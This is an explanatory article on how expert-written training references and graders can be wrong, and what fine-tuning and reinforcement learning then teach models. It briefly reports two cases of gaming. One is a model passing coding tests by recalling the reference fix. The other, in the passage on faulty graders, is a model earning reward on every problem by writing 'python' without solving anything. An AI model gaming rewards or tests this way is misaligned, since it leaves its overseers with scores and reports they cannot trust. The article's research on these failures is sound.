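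Ortega and colleagues also simulated a player choosing among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The player imitated an expert who knew the best machine and chose it 60% of the time. In three published runs of twenty rounds, a player that treated its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine twice. A player that learned only from the payouts had mostly settled on the best machine by the end of each run.

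Correcting the error requires an expert who knows the hidden fact to watch the model act and show what they would have done at each point, including after the model's mistakes. Recorded replies, however good, don't show this, because no employee in them continued from an invented date.

It is less certain how much the problem matters for real chatbots, because the derivation assumes a model that has learned the records perfectly and the simulation is tiny. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the conversation reveals most of what the expert knew, and none when the model can see the hidden fact.

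### Facts the base model never learned

The other kind of mismatch comes from the expert's own knowledge rather than a file. A physician may mention a rare interaction with warfarin that she remembers from a specialist journal, but that the base model saw once or never in its training data. Training on her answer pushes especially hard to make such improbable words more likely.

In 2023, two researchers argued that training a model to copy correct expert answers could teach it to hallucinate. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in his talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that supervised learning isn't enough to avoid the problem. According to The Decoder, he compared a language model to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and distinguished wrong guesses from failures to express uncertainty or to abandon an earlier mistake. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist,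 had wondered why learning from human-written answers wouldn't be enough, but in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) he concluded that one argument made reinforcement learning necessary for models like ChatGPT.

The hypothesis is that the effect of a correct answer depends on whether the base model already contains the fact. If it does, the model can learn to report what it has stored. If it doesn't, the model can only memorise the answer or learn to produce something plausible, and a habit of producing something plausible will carry over to other questions. Training can also teach a model to withhold facts it has stored, if a contractor writes "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered.

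Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used short factual questions based on Wikidata, a public database, and PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always chose the most likely next token, plus 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four groups.

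| Group | Likeliest answer | Random answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when test accuracy was usually at its best, it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and test accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the examples were unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of them were.

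Much of the loss came from facts the model used to get right. On test questions in the highly known group, the model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at its best point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned).

The harm also spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

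Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, and so did removing the unknown examples. But training on only the best-known facts worked less well than training on less familiar ones. A model trained on "maybe known" facts reached 43.6% overall, against 40.5% for one trained on "highly known" facts, apparently because it learned to retrieve facts it knew less firmly. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in a Llama model with eight billion parameters. After training on 1,920 examples, its average accuracy was 45% with facts it had never got right, 58% with facts it had got right about half the time, and 54% with facts it had nearly always got right.

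The answers in these experiments were a few words long, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. They also could not show why accuracy fell.

### Guessing or forgetting?

A loss of accuracy could mean that the model has learned to guess, or that new facts have damaged its memory of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated these explanations by training models on invented places. Some had names that combined real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes instead. The model had no prior knowledge of either kind, so a general habit of guessing should have reduced accuracy equally in both cases.

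New facts seem to overwrite similar old ones. After training on a million invented names, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points from its peak, compared with at most 4 points after a million codes. With 10,000 facts, names that mixed real fragments with code caused a loss between those of invented names and codes, and the loss grew as the names came closer to real ones in the model's internal representation.

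This is evidence against guessing as the main cause of the accuracy loss that Gekhman and colleagues measured, but it doesn't rule out the habit that Schulman and Goldberg had in mind. Kaplan and colleagues tested questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so they didn't measure whether it had become more likely to invent answers to questions it could never answer. A model might also learn to guess about codes without starting to guess about real cities.

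A developer can reduce forgetting without changing the references. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained the model on old and new facts together, with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. The loss of old knowledge shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. They also tried updating only the attention layers. The model then kept its old facts and learned to answer in the right format, but learned almost none of the new facts.

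### Deleting what the model can't recall

In *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026), Becker, Kemmler and colleagues moved the test from short factual questions to ordinary reference answers. Their method rewrites human answers so that they contain only what the base model can recall. They applied it to 3,468 English prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a volunteer-written data set, and trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on the rewritten answers.

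A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, split each answer into claims, about 18 on average. It set aside the 38% that needed no stored knowledge, such as opinions and remarks about the context. For each remaining claim it wrote five questions, and the base model answered each question twice without seeing the original answer. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each of the ten replies supported the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated. A claim stayed if at least two of the five questions got a supporting reply and no more than two got a contradicting one. GPT-5-mini removed the claims that failed this test and edited the remaining text to read smoothly. Where too little was left, it replaced the whole answer with a refusal.

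The procedure deleted 8,199 claims, about a fifth of those it tested, and turned 302 answers into refusals. Becker and colleagues then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and for descriptions of 500 people, places and other subjects, and checked the claims against Wikipedia or web pages. They also tried an older filter that needs less computation, which deletes claims with wording to which the base model assigns a low probability.

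| Measure | Original answers | Improbable claims deleted | Unrecalled claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: refusals | 4 | 3 | 252 |
| Biographies: supported claims | 5,061 | 5,043 | 2,561 |
| Biographies: share supported | 36% | 45% | 56% |
| Descriptions: refusals | 2 | 0 | 55 |
| Descriptions: supported claims | 8,059 | 8,111 | 6,157 |
| Descriptions: share supported | 77% | 81% | 84% |

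Judging from the percentages, the new method cut false claims in the biographies from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported claims. The older filter removed about a third of the false claims and almost no true ones. Which method is better depends on how much harm a false claim does. Refusing was usually right, since nearly all the refusals concerned subjects that the ordinary model had made things up about. But the rewritten data also led the model to refuse some well-known subjects. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

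A further experiment gives the best evidence that unknown facts in the references cause a model to make things up. Becker and colleagues made three training sets from the same prompts. In every set, the same 302 prompts had refusals and the same 1,777 had full answers, but the sets differed in which claims the full answers kept. When the model knew all the factual claims in those answers, it refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, and evidence supported 52% of the claims it made. When it knew half of them, it refused 13, and evidence supported 40% of its claims. When it knew none, it refused 4, and evidence supported 39%. Examples of refusal therefore did little good when the other references stated facts the model didn't know. The full answers also differed somewhat in length between the sets, and the experiment covered only one base model.

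The method checks whether the base model can recall a claim, but not whether the claim is true. One volunteer had correctly written that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. In all ten replies, the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the method deleted the correct figure. Another volunteer had traced a lyric to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The base model attributed it to a U2 song every time, so the method replaced the answer with a refusal. The method would also keep a mistake that the expert and the base model share.

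It also deletes some claims by mistake. It deleted the year in which Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania, although the base model gave the right year in nine replies out of ten. This happened because the questions also asked for the city, and three of them got a wrong city in reply. For about a fifth of the deleted claims, no reply contradicted the claim, but it was deleted because too few replies were judged to support it.

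GPT-5-mini cost $44, or a little over a cent per answer. That is far less than an expert's fee, but it excludes the cost of running the base model, and long professional answers contain more claims and harder ones. Becker and colleagues consider the procedure too heavy for large training sets. A developer would also have to repeat it for each new base model, because each has different gaps.

### Choosing a remedy

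Deleting a claim makes most sense when it is incidental, like a date in an answer about something else. When the claim is what the user asked for, deleting it leaves nothing useful, so the remaining options are to teach the model to say it doesn't know or to give it the source.

Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which the model didn't know half the answers and replaced those answers with "I don't know." At its best point in training, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43% right and 57% wrong. The retrained model got 36% right and 22% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. That is 7 points fewer right answers and 35 points fewer wrong ones, a good trade if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. The gain also lasted through long training, which had made the ordinary model worse.

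Someone has to probe the base model before an expert can write these answers, because they depend on what the model has learned. The payment question doesn't require probing. If the deployed model won't have access to customers' files, "I can't see your payment date" is the right reference for every base model.

Later stages of training can also help. Becker and colleagues ran their biography test on versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from several stages. The share of supported claims rose from 31% after supervised fine-tuning to 52% after preference training and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the same base model on rewritten answers alone gave 47%. Nobody has yet shown whether using both methods would combine the gains.

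When a source exists, supplying it is better than deletion or refusal because the customer gets the date. If the file is in the prompt, "Friday" is the only answer consistent with it, and training teaches the model to read the file instead of guessing. For general knowledge, the model can search for documents and read them before it answers. Becker and colleagues recommend adding facts this way, or through further training on ordinary text, rather than through reference answers.

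The model has to have the source both in training and in use, and the reference answer has to contain only what the source supports. Experts often add more than that. In one set of replies by support staff, about a quarter of the claims lacked full support in the available sources. If such replies remain in the training set, the model learns to add unsupported details even when it has the file. A developer can also include the same question twice, once with the file and the answer "Friday", and once without the file and with the answer "I can't see your payment date", so that the model learns to name a day only when the file is there to provide it.

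## How often are expert-written references wrong, or worse than what models now write?

Training on expert-written answers can teach a model to make things up even when the answers are correct, and some of them are wrong. Developers seldom publish their training references, so most known error rates come from tests, where experts wrote the answers and other experts later checked them.

Audits of tests give only indirect evidence about training targets, but they are relevant because people from the same professions write both test answers and training references, sometimes through the same companies. Scale AI, for example, helped build one of the tests.

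### What counts as an error

Auditors use the word "error" for several different faults. The reference may be wrong, as when a physician writes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. The question may be ambiguous, as when the prompt mentions only "a painkiller" and "a blood thinner" and the right answer depends on which drugs are meant. Or the reference may be correct but the grader too strict, as when it accepts only replies that contain the word "paracetamol" and so rejects a correct reply that uses the American name, acetaminophen.

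A model that copies a wrong reference answer learns to say something false. If the question is ambiguous, copying the reference trains the model to assume details the user never gave, much as the employees' replies about payment dates did. A grader that is too strict does no harm to this kind of training, which doesn't use a grader.

*HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of the test Humanity's Last Exam, also lists faults in the worked solutions. A solution can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning, or through reasoning that sounds more certain than it should. Grading only the final answer misses these faults, but a model trained on the expert's full solution learns them along with the correct answer.

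### Wrong answers in science and mathematics

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the leading models of the time. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which put the set together, kept only questions that the models failed, then had experts review them in two stages.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, later used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. Whether the remaining 20% were correct depended on how one read the question or the evidence.

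A published paper can be wrong too, so a contradicted answer isn't always a mistake. By September 2025, the test's organisers had reported their own check, in which several experts reviewed a subset of questions centred on health. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every answer that at least one expert disputed would raise the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how much disagreement each required before counting an answer as wrong.

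Ríos traces the high error rate to the rule that models had to fail every question. A model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong reference appears to fail, so the rule keeps the question. Suppose a share e of the submitted questions have wrong references, that models answer a share a of the sound questions correctly, and that they never match a wrong reference. Among the questions that survive the filter, the share with wrong references is

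e / [ e + (1 − e)(1 − a) ].

Suppose a filter keeps only the questions that models get wrong. If 5% of the submitted references are wrong and models can answer half of the sound questions, about 10% of the remaining references are wrong. That share rises to 21% if models can answer 80% of the sound questions, and to more than half if they can answer 95%. So as models improve, expert mistakes make up more of what the filter keeps. Developers who buy training references also look for prompts that their current model gets wrong, so the share of wrong references in their data can rise in the same way.

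FrontierMath had an even higher error rate. Mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems for Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, and a typical problem takes a researcher several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June after a human review and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. The rate was 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in the hardest.

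Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on an agency's blog, reports that scores rose for all models after the correction and that their ranking stayed much the same. If so, some correct answers to the faulty problems had been marked wrong.

### Tests that reject working code

In coding benchmarks, the reference is usually correct and the grading is at fault. SWE-bench uses bugs reported in public software projects. The reference, or gold patch, is an engineer's fix for the bug. A model sees the bug report and the old code, writes its own fix, and succeeds if the fix passes a set of automated tests, many of which came with the engineer's change.

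In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three to each problem, and published the 500 they selected as SWE-bench Verified. Even this set had many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team re-checked any fault they found. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

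- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the bug report didn't mention. One set of tests failed any solution that lacked a function named "get_annotation", though a programmer could fix the bug without it.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. One engineer had fixed three bugs in a single change, and the tests covered all three, but the model saw the report of only one.
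- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It comes to 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set, since the audit left out the other 362. The difference between 16% and 59% is also a real example of how faulty items are concentrated among those a model gets wrong.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34% of all public tasks. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

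Some of the SWE-bench Pro tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests may help to explain how.

A model can also pass a broken test by remembering the reference. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the bug report. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the report hardly hinted at, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

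The percentages in these audits make gold patches look worse as training targets than they are, since most of the patches do fix the bug. The patch that fixed three bugs would still be a poor target, because the engineer had seen three bug reports and the model would see only one. Training on it would teach the model to make changes that nobody had requested.

### From test answers to training references

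These percentages do not carry over directly to training data. Test questions often lie at the edge of what experts know, but most physicians could answer the question about warfarin correctly. On the other hand, test answers usually get more scrutiny than training references, which may get a single reviewer paid by the hour. Even so, errors remained in Humanity's Last Exam after two stages of review, and in SWE-bench Verified after three engineers had reviewed each problem.

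Easier material has errors too. Physicians who re-labelled MedCalc-Bench, a set of routine medical calculations, found wrong answers in it.

The filter probably affects the error rate more than the difficulty of the subject does. Suppose physicians get only 2% of their references wrong, and the model already answers 90% of the prompts correctly. If the developer throws out every prompt where the model agrees with the reference, 17% of the remaining references are wrong, by the formula above. Those are the references a developer pays most for, so an ordinary rate of human error can become a serious problem.

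### When the model writes the better answer

A reference can be entirely true and still be worse than what the model would have written. Machine translation researchers have found this with some human translations. In medicine, the best evidence comes from two tests that OpenAI built.

For HealthBench (2025), 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations about health, with about 48,000 criteria for grading the replies. OpenAI also asked doctors to write replies, some from scratch and some by editing a model's answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors who worked alone scored lowest. Doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024, but not those of the newest models in April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3.

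HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, covers the questions that clinicians themselves put to a chatbot, such as requests for advice on a case or help with a document. OpenAI selected 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, and doctors wrote a rubric for each. The doctors who wrote comparison answers had unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores out of 100:

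| Who wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Omissions and mistakes both lower the score, so 43.7 doesn't mean that doctors were wrong more than half the time. Each criterion carries points, some of them negative, and the score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points. Suppose a rubric for the warfarin question gives 10 points for advising against ibuprofen, 5 for naming bleeding as the reason, 3 for an alternative and 2 for mentioning the clinic. The answer "No, the bleeding risk is too high" then scores 15 out of 20, or 75%, though all of it is true. The total doesn't show whether omissions or mistakes lowered the doctors' score more.

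Some of the gaps in the table are also small. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, ran their own system on the same 525 cases and estimated that its score had a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 2.3 points. If the other scores are equally uncertain and independent, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 3.3 points. GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead over the doctors could then be chance, but the 15.3-point lead of OpenAI's clinician product would be too large to explain that way.

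### Can we trust the comparison with doctors?

OpenAI built the test and sells the product that scored highest. Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that OpenAI published total scores without the individual answers, margins of error or full settings. They also have an interest in the results, because they work for TietAI, whose medical system scored 62.7 in their tests. But they show that settings affect scores. In 22% of the cases, the clinician asks a follow-up question. When they gave their system the whole conversation instead of only the last message, its score rose by five or six points, more than GPT-5.4's lead over the doctors. OpenAI hasn't documented which method it used.

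The choice of cases probably lowered the models' scores. About a third came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The product may score much higher than 59 on everyday work. According to The Decoder, doctors who tried it on 6,924 conversations from their clinical work rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate, though this figure too comes from OpenAI.

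A language model also did the grading. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1's judgments agreed with doctors' about as often as doctors agreed with one another. This suggests the grading is reliable on average, but the grader could still slightly favour text from its own family of models. In HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 was both the grader and one of the models tested. Cruz and Rey-Blanco had two models grade the same answers from their system, which runs on Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 gave the answers 62.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 65.9. The gap is consistent with each grader favouring its own family, but the two models may simply apply different standards. Grading the doctors' answers with a second model would be a better check.

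Length is a more serious problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional therefore subtracts about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports HealthBench Professional scores with the same adjustment.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco cut their system's average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, which reduced the length penalty by 4.7 points. The score from GPT-5.4 rose by only 1.1 points, so the shorter answers must have lost about 3.6 points on the criteria. For this system, an extra 1,000 characters gained about 2.3 points on the criteria and lost 2.9 to the penalty, so the penalty roughly cancels the advantage of length. It doesn't help a doctor who writes 600 characters, incurs no penalty and leaves half of the criteria unmet.

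OpenAI points out that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. This is a good reason not to conclude that a chatbot is the better doctor, since most of a doctor's work happens away from the keyboard. But a reference writer has to produce chat-style replies, so the doctors' lack of practice doesn't make their answers any better as references.

So for medical questions of this kind, a typical doctor's answer is probably no longer a better target than the best model's. But Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored zero on 80 of the 525 cases, and they attribute 63% of its zeros to missing knowledge, such as a guideline it failed to recall or find. An expert who knows that guideline can still write a useful reference.

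The doctors in this comparison also did worse than the models by standards that doctors had set. A physician reading an answer may notice a missing warning that she would have forgotten to include in her own. OpenAI now relies heavily on this ability. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses from its models, and OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and other criteria.

### Why experts get references wrong

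Lack of time is the most obvious cause. The experts behind Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. That is enough time to see that a question looks difficult, but not to work through it. More time doesn't solve everything, though, since the doctors in HealthBench Professional had as much as they wanted.

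Few experts know much beyond their own specialty, and this applies to the people who check references as well as those who write them. In the organisers' re-check of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert objected to the answers to about 7% of the questions and the fuller review didn't uphold the objection, which accounts for the gap between 25% and 18%. A developer who relies on one reviewer will therefore reject some correct references and accept some wrong ones.

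Professional knowledge also goes out of date. For years, dentists gave clindamycin to patients who were allergic to penicillin and at risk of a heart infection. The American Heart Association has since dropped the drug from its recommendations, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco wrote the change into their system's safety check. A dentist who missed the update would still write the old advice. A reference that was correct before the update is now wrong too, and a developer who bought it then may still be training on it. Mathematics has a similar problem, since *HLE-Verified* has a category for questions that later results have made invalid.

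Sometimes an expert knows the subject but lacks details about the case. The physician who answers the warfarin question has no test results and can't ask the patient's age, so she has to make assumptions, and her reviewer may make different ones. OpenAI blames missing context for many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro. Engineers often settle the details of a fix in long discussions with the people who reported the bug, and the bug report alone omits some of what they agreed on.

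Finally, the expert may have let a chatbot write the answer, as some contractors on OpenAI projects did. A developer who doesn't notice pays an expert's fee for a chatbot's answer, including any mistakes in it, and reviewers are less likely to question the answer because it has an expert's name on it.

These causes can produce random or shared errors. A tired physician may make a random error, such as misplacing a decimal point in one answer, and get the next one right. A second physician will probably notice the mistake. An outdated rule, or a mistake in a chatbot that many contractors use, produces a shared error, repeated in hundreds of references. Extra reviewers help much less against shared errors because many of them believe the same thing.

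## What does a model learn from references that are wrong?

Wrong references do less damage when their errors are random than when they are shared, and a simple vote shows why.

Suppose three physicians answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and the developer keeps the majority's answer. If they err independently, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

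0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and with five physicians the figure rises to 83.7%. Suppose instead that the physicians all learned from the same outdated textbook and make the same mistakes. They always agree, so the majority is right 70% of the time however many physicians the developer hires, and the developer can't find the mistakes by looking for disagreement. Most real panels probably fall between these two cases. If every physician follows an outdated rule on 10% of the questions and errs independently on the rest, a larger panel can bring the majority's accuracy close to 90% but never above it.

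A model treats similar prompts alike, so many references on one topic work a little like a panel of experts, even though supervised fine-tuning involves no vote and developers often buy only one reference per prompt. Suppose a developer has 100 references about blood thinners and painkillers, and 30 are wrong. If they are wrong in 30 different ways, each mistake makes up 1% of the references and the correct advice makes up 70%. If all 30 repeat the same outdated rule, training moves the model towards giving that rule 30% of the time. If those 30 are also the only references about patients over 65, the model could learn to give nearly all older patients the outdated advice.

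### Random mistakes against one false rule

The mixture result implies that a perfect learner does not favor correct references over wrong ones. If half the references are right and half are wrong, it should give right and wrong answers equally often. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether real models do this.

Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The mistakes were random in one version of the data, while in another they all came from one false rule for each type of problem.

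Models with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution when the mistakes in their training data were random, and 48.8% when the mistakes followed one false rule. A model that only reproduced its training data would have scored 50% in both cases. The score under the false rule was slightly lower than that because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the correct one got 49.3%. The models therefore favored correct solutions, modestly, only when the mistakes were random.

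These percentages depend on how one counts the wrong solutions. Researchers usually compare the correct answer with a single wrong one and check which the model finds more probable. Suppose a mistake can take ten forms, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. The correct solution wins every comparison by ten to one, although the model doesn't favour truth at all. Krestnikov instead added up every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

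share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrong_N)].

In this example the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%, as it should be. The real problems had 12 possible wrong solutions on average. When Krestnikov counted only the wrong solution in the training data, the correct solution's share appeared to be 77.6% instead of 59.0%, which made the preference for truth look three times as large. Because of the fairer measure, Krestnikov also withdrew three claims from the paper's first version: that the preference appears in models of every size, that it grows with the complexity of the false rule, and that models slightly prefer a consistent false rule to the truth.

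Models could also learn which mistake went with which problem. In a later experiment with 474-million-parameter models, Krestnikov made the form of the mistake depend on the last digit of one number in the problem. The models then solved problems that were not in their training data.

| Wrong solutions in the training data | Correct solution's share of the probability |
|---|---|
| None | 97.2% |
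| Random mistakes | 54.9% |
| One false rule | 49.9% |
| Mistakes that depend on a visible digit | 43.4% |

The order stayed the same in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. In the medical example above, the patient's age would be the equivalent of the visible digit. The 43.4% doesn't mean that the models had adopted the false system. When the correct solution was compared only with the wrong solution that matched the digit, the correct one still got 65.1%. Krestnikov couldn't tell whether the models had moved towards the false system or just had a weaker preference for the right answer.

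The number of wrong solutions mattered too. With four random mistakes for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, above the 20% that copying the data would give. Making wrong solutions more common had a much larger effect when they followed a false rule. When 60% of the solutions followed it, models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90%. Comparing pairs is fair here because the rule allows only one wrong solution per problem. By analogy, if most of a profession still follows an outdated rule, a few up-to-date experts among the contractors won't be enough to correct the model.

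Krestnikov is the study's only author, and the study used synthetic mathematics and models far smaller than commercial ones. On the main data set, models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference for truth over random mistakes. It's also unclear which false rules escape correction, because in one experiment a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication lost to the correct solution, which had 55.6%.

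Krestnikov's models were trained from scratch, which is the biggest difference from fine-tuning on reference answers. A developer fine-tunes a base model that has already been trained on many medical texts, and this prior knowledge may help the model avoid learning a physician's mistake. Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable model outperforms the flawed labels it learns from, relies on such knowledge. But if the medical texts contain the same outdated rule as the references, prior knowledge makes the problem worse.

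### When a wrong reference sets the reward

In reinforcement learning, the model doesn't copy the reference, so a wrong reference can harm it only through the reward. Most experiments use mathematics or code. In mathematics, the reference is usually a short final answer, and a program gives the model a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't.

If the reference is wrong and none of the model's answers match it, every answer scores 0. No answer is above average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt and the computing time is mostly wasted. If the model already makes the same mistake in a few of its answers, those answers match the reference, and the model learns to make the mistake more often.

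Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared these two cases by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. They replaced part of the references with text the model was unlikely ever to write in some runs, and with wrong answers the model had just given in others. They averaged its scores on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

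| Share of references that were wrong | Mathematics, answers the model wouldn't give | Mathematics, the model's own mistakes | Other subjects, answers the model wouldn't give | Other subjects, the model's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

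Before this training, the model scored 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 in the other subjects. With 90% of the references replaced by text it wouldn't write, the model still improved a lot, although only 80 correct references remained. With 90% replaced by its own mistakes, it ended up worse than it started. With 30% to 70% replaced, the kind of mistake hardly affected the mathematics scores but made a difference of 5 to 8 points in other subjects. Yang and colleagues kept updating the wrong references to match the model's latest mistakes, which is harsher than training on an expert's mistakes, which stay the same throughout.

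Correct references also helped the model with problems whose own references were wrong. When half the references were wrong, the model's accuracy early in training rose about as fast on problems with wrong references as on problems with correct ones. Its accuracy on the problems with wrong references fell behind only later.

The same influence across problems explains why shared errors are worse than random ones in reinforcement learning. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, their grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They kept the number of grader's mistakes constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

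If a grader accepts "37" as the answer to 6 × 7, rewarding that answer makes the model a little more likely to write "37" for every multiplication problem, because the same parameters handle them all. Training on the other 63 problems counteracts this if the grader rejects "37" there, but not if it accepts "37" everywhere. Li and colleagues found that before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the answers that would have earned a reward were wrong. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but rose to 16.0% when all the problems had the same one. Accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0% respectively. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

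The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%. Larger training steps could also make the model adopt mistakes that only one problem rewarded. In this experiment the right answer always earned a reward too, whereas a grader with a wrong reference usually rejects the right answer.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty grading and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. In one experiment they describe, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model ended at 0.6% accuracy on arithmetic instead of 85.6%, because it could earn the reward on every problem without solving any.

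### How many wrong references are too many?

Random errors in grading are the easiest kind to analyse. Suppose a grader rejects a right answer with probability a and accepts a wrong one with probability b. A right answer then earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b, so the advantage of being right is

J = 1 − a − b.

A grader that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.5, which is the 80% of right answers it accepts minus the 30% of wrong ones. It still favors right answers, but the training signal is half as strong as a perfect grader's. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that such errors mainly slow learning as long as J is above zero. At zero, right and wrong answers get the same average reward, so the model can't learn from it which are right. Below zero, wrong answers get more reward on average, so training makes the model less accurate.

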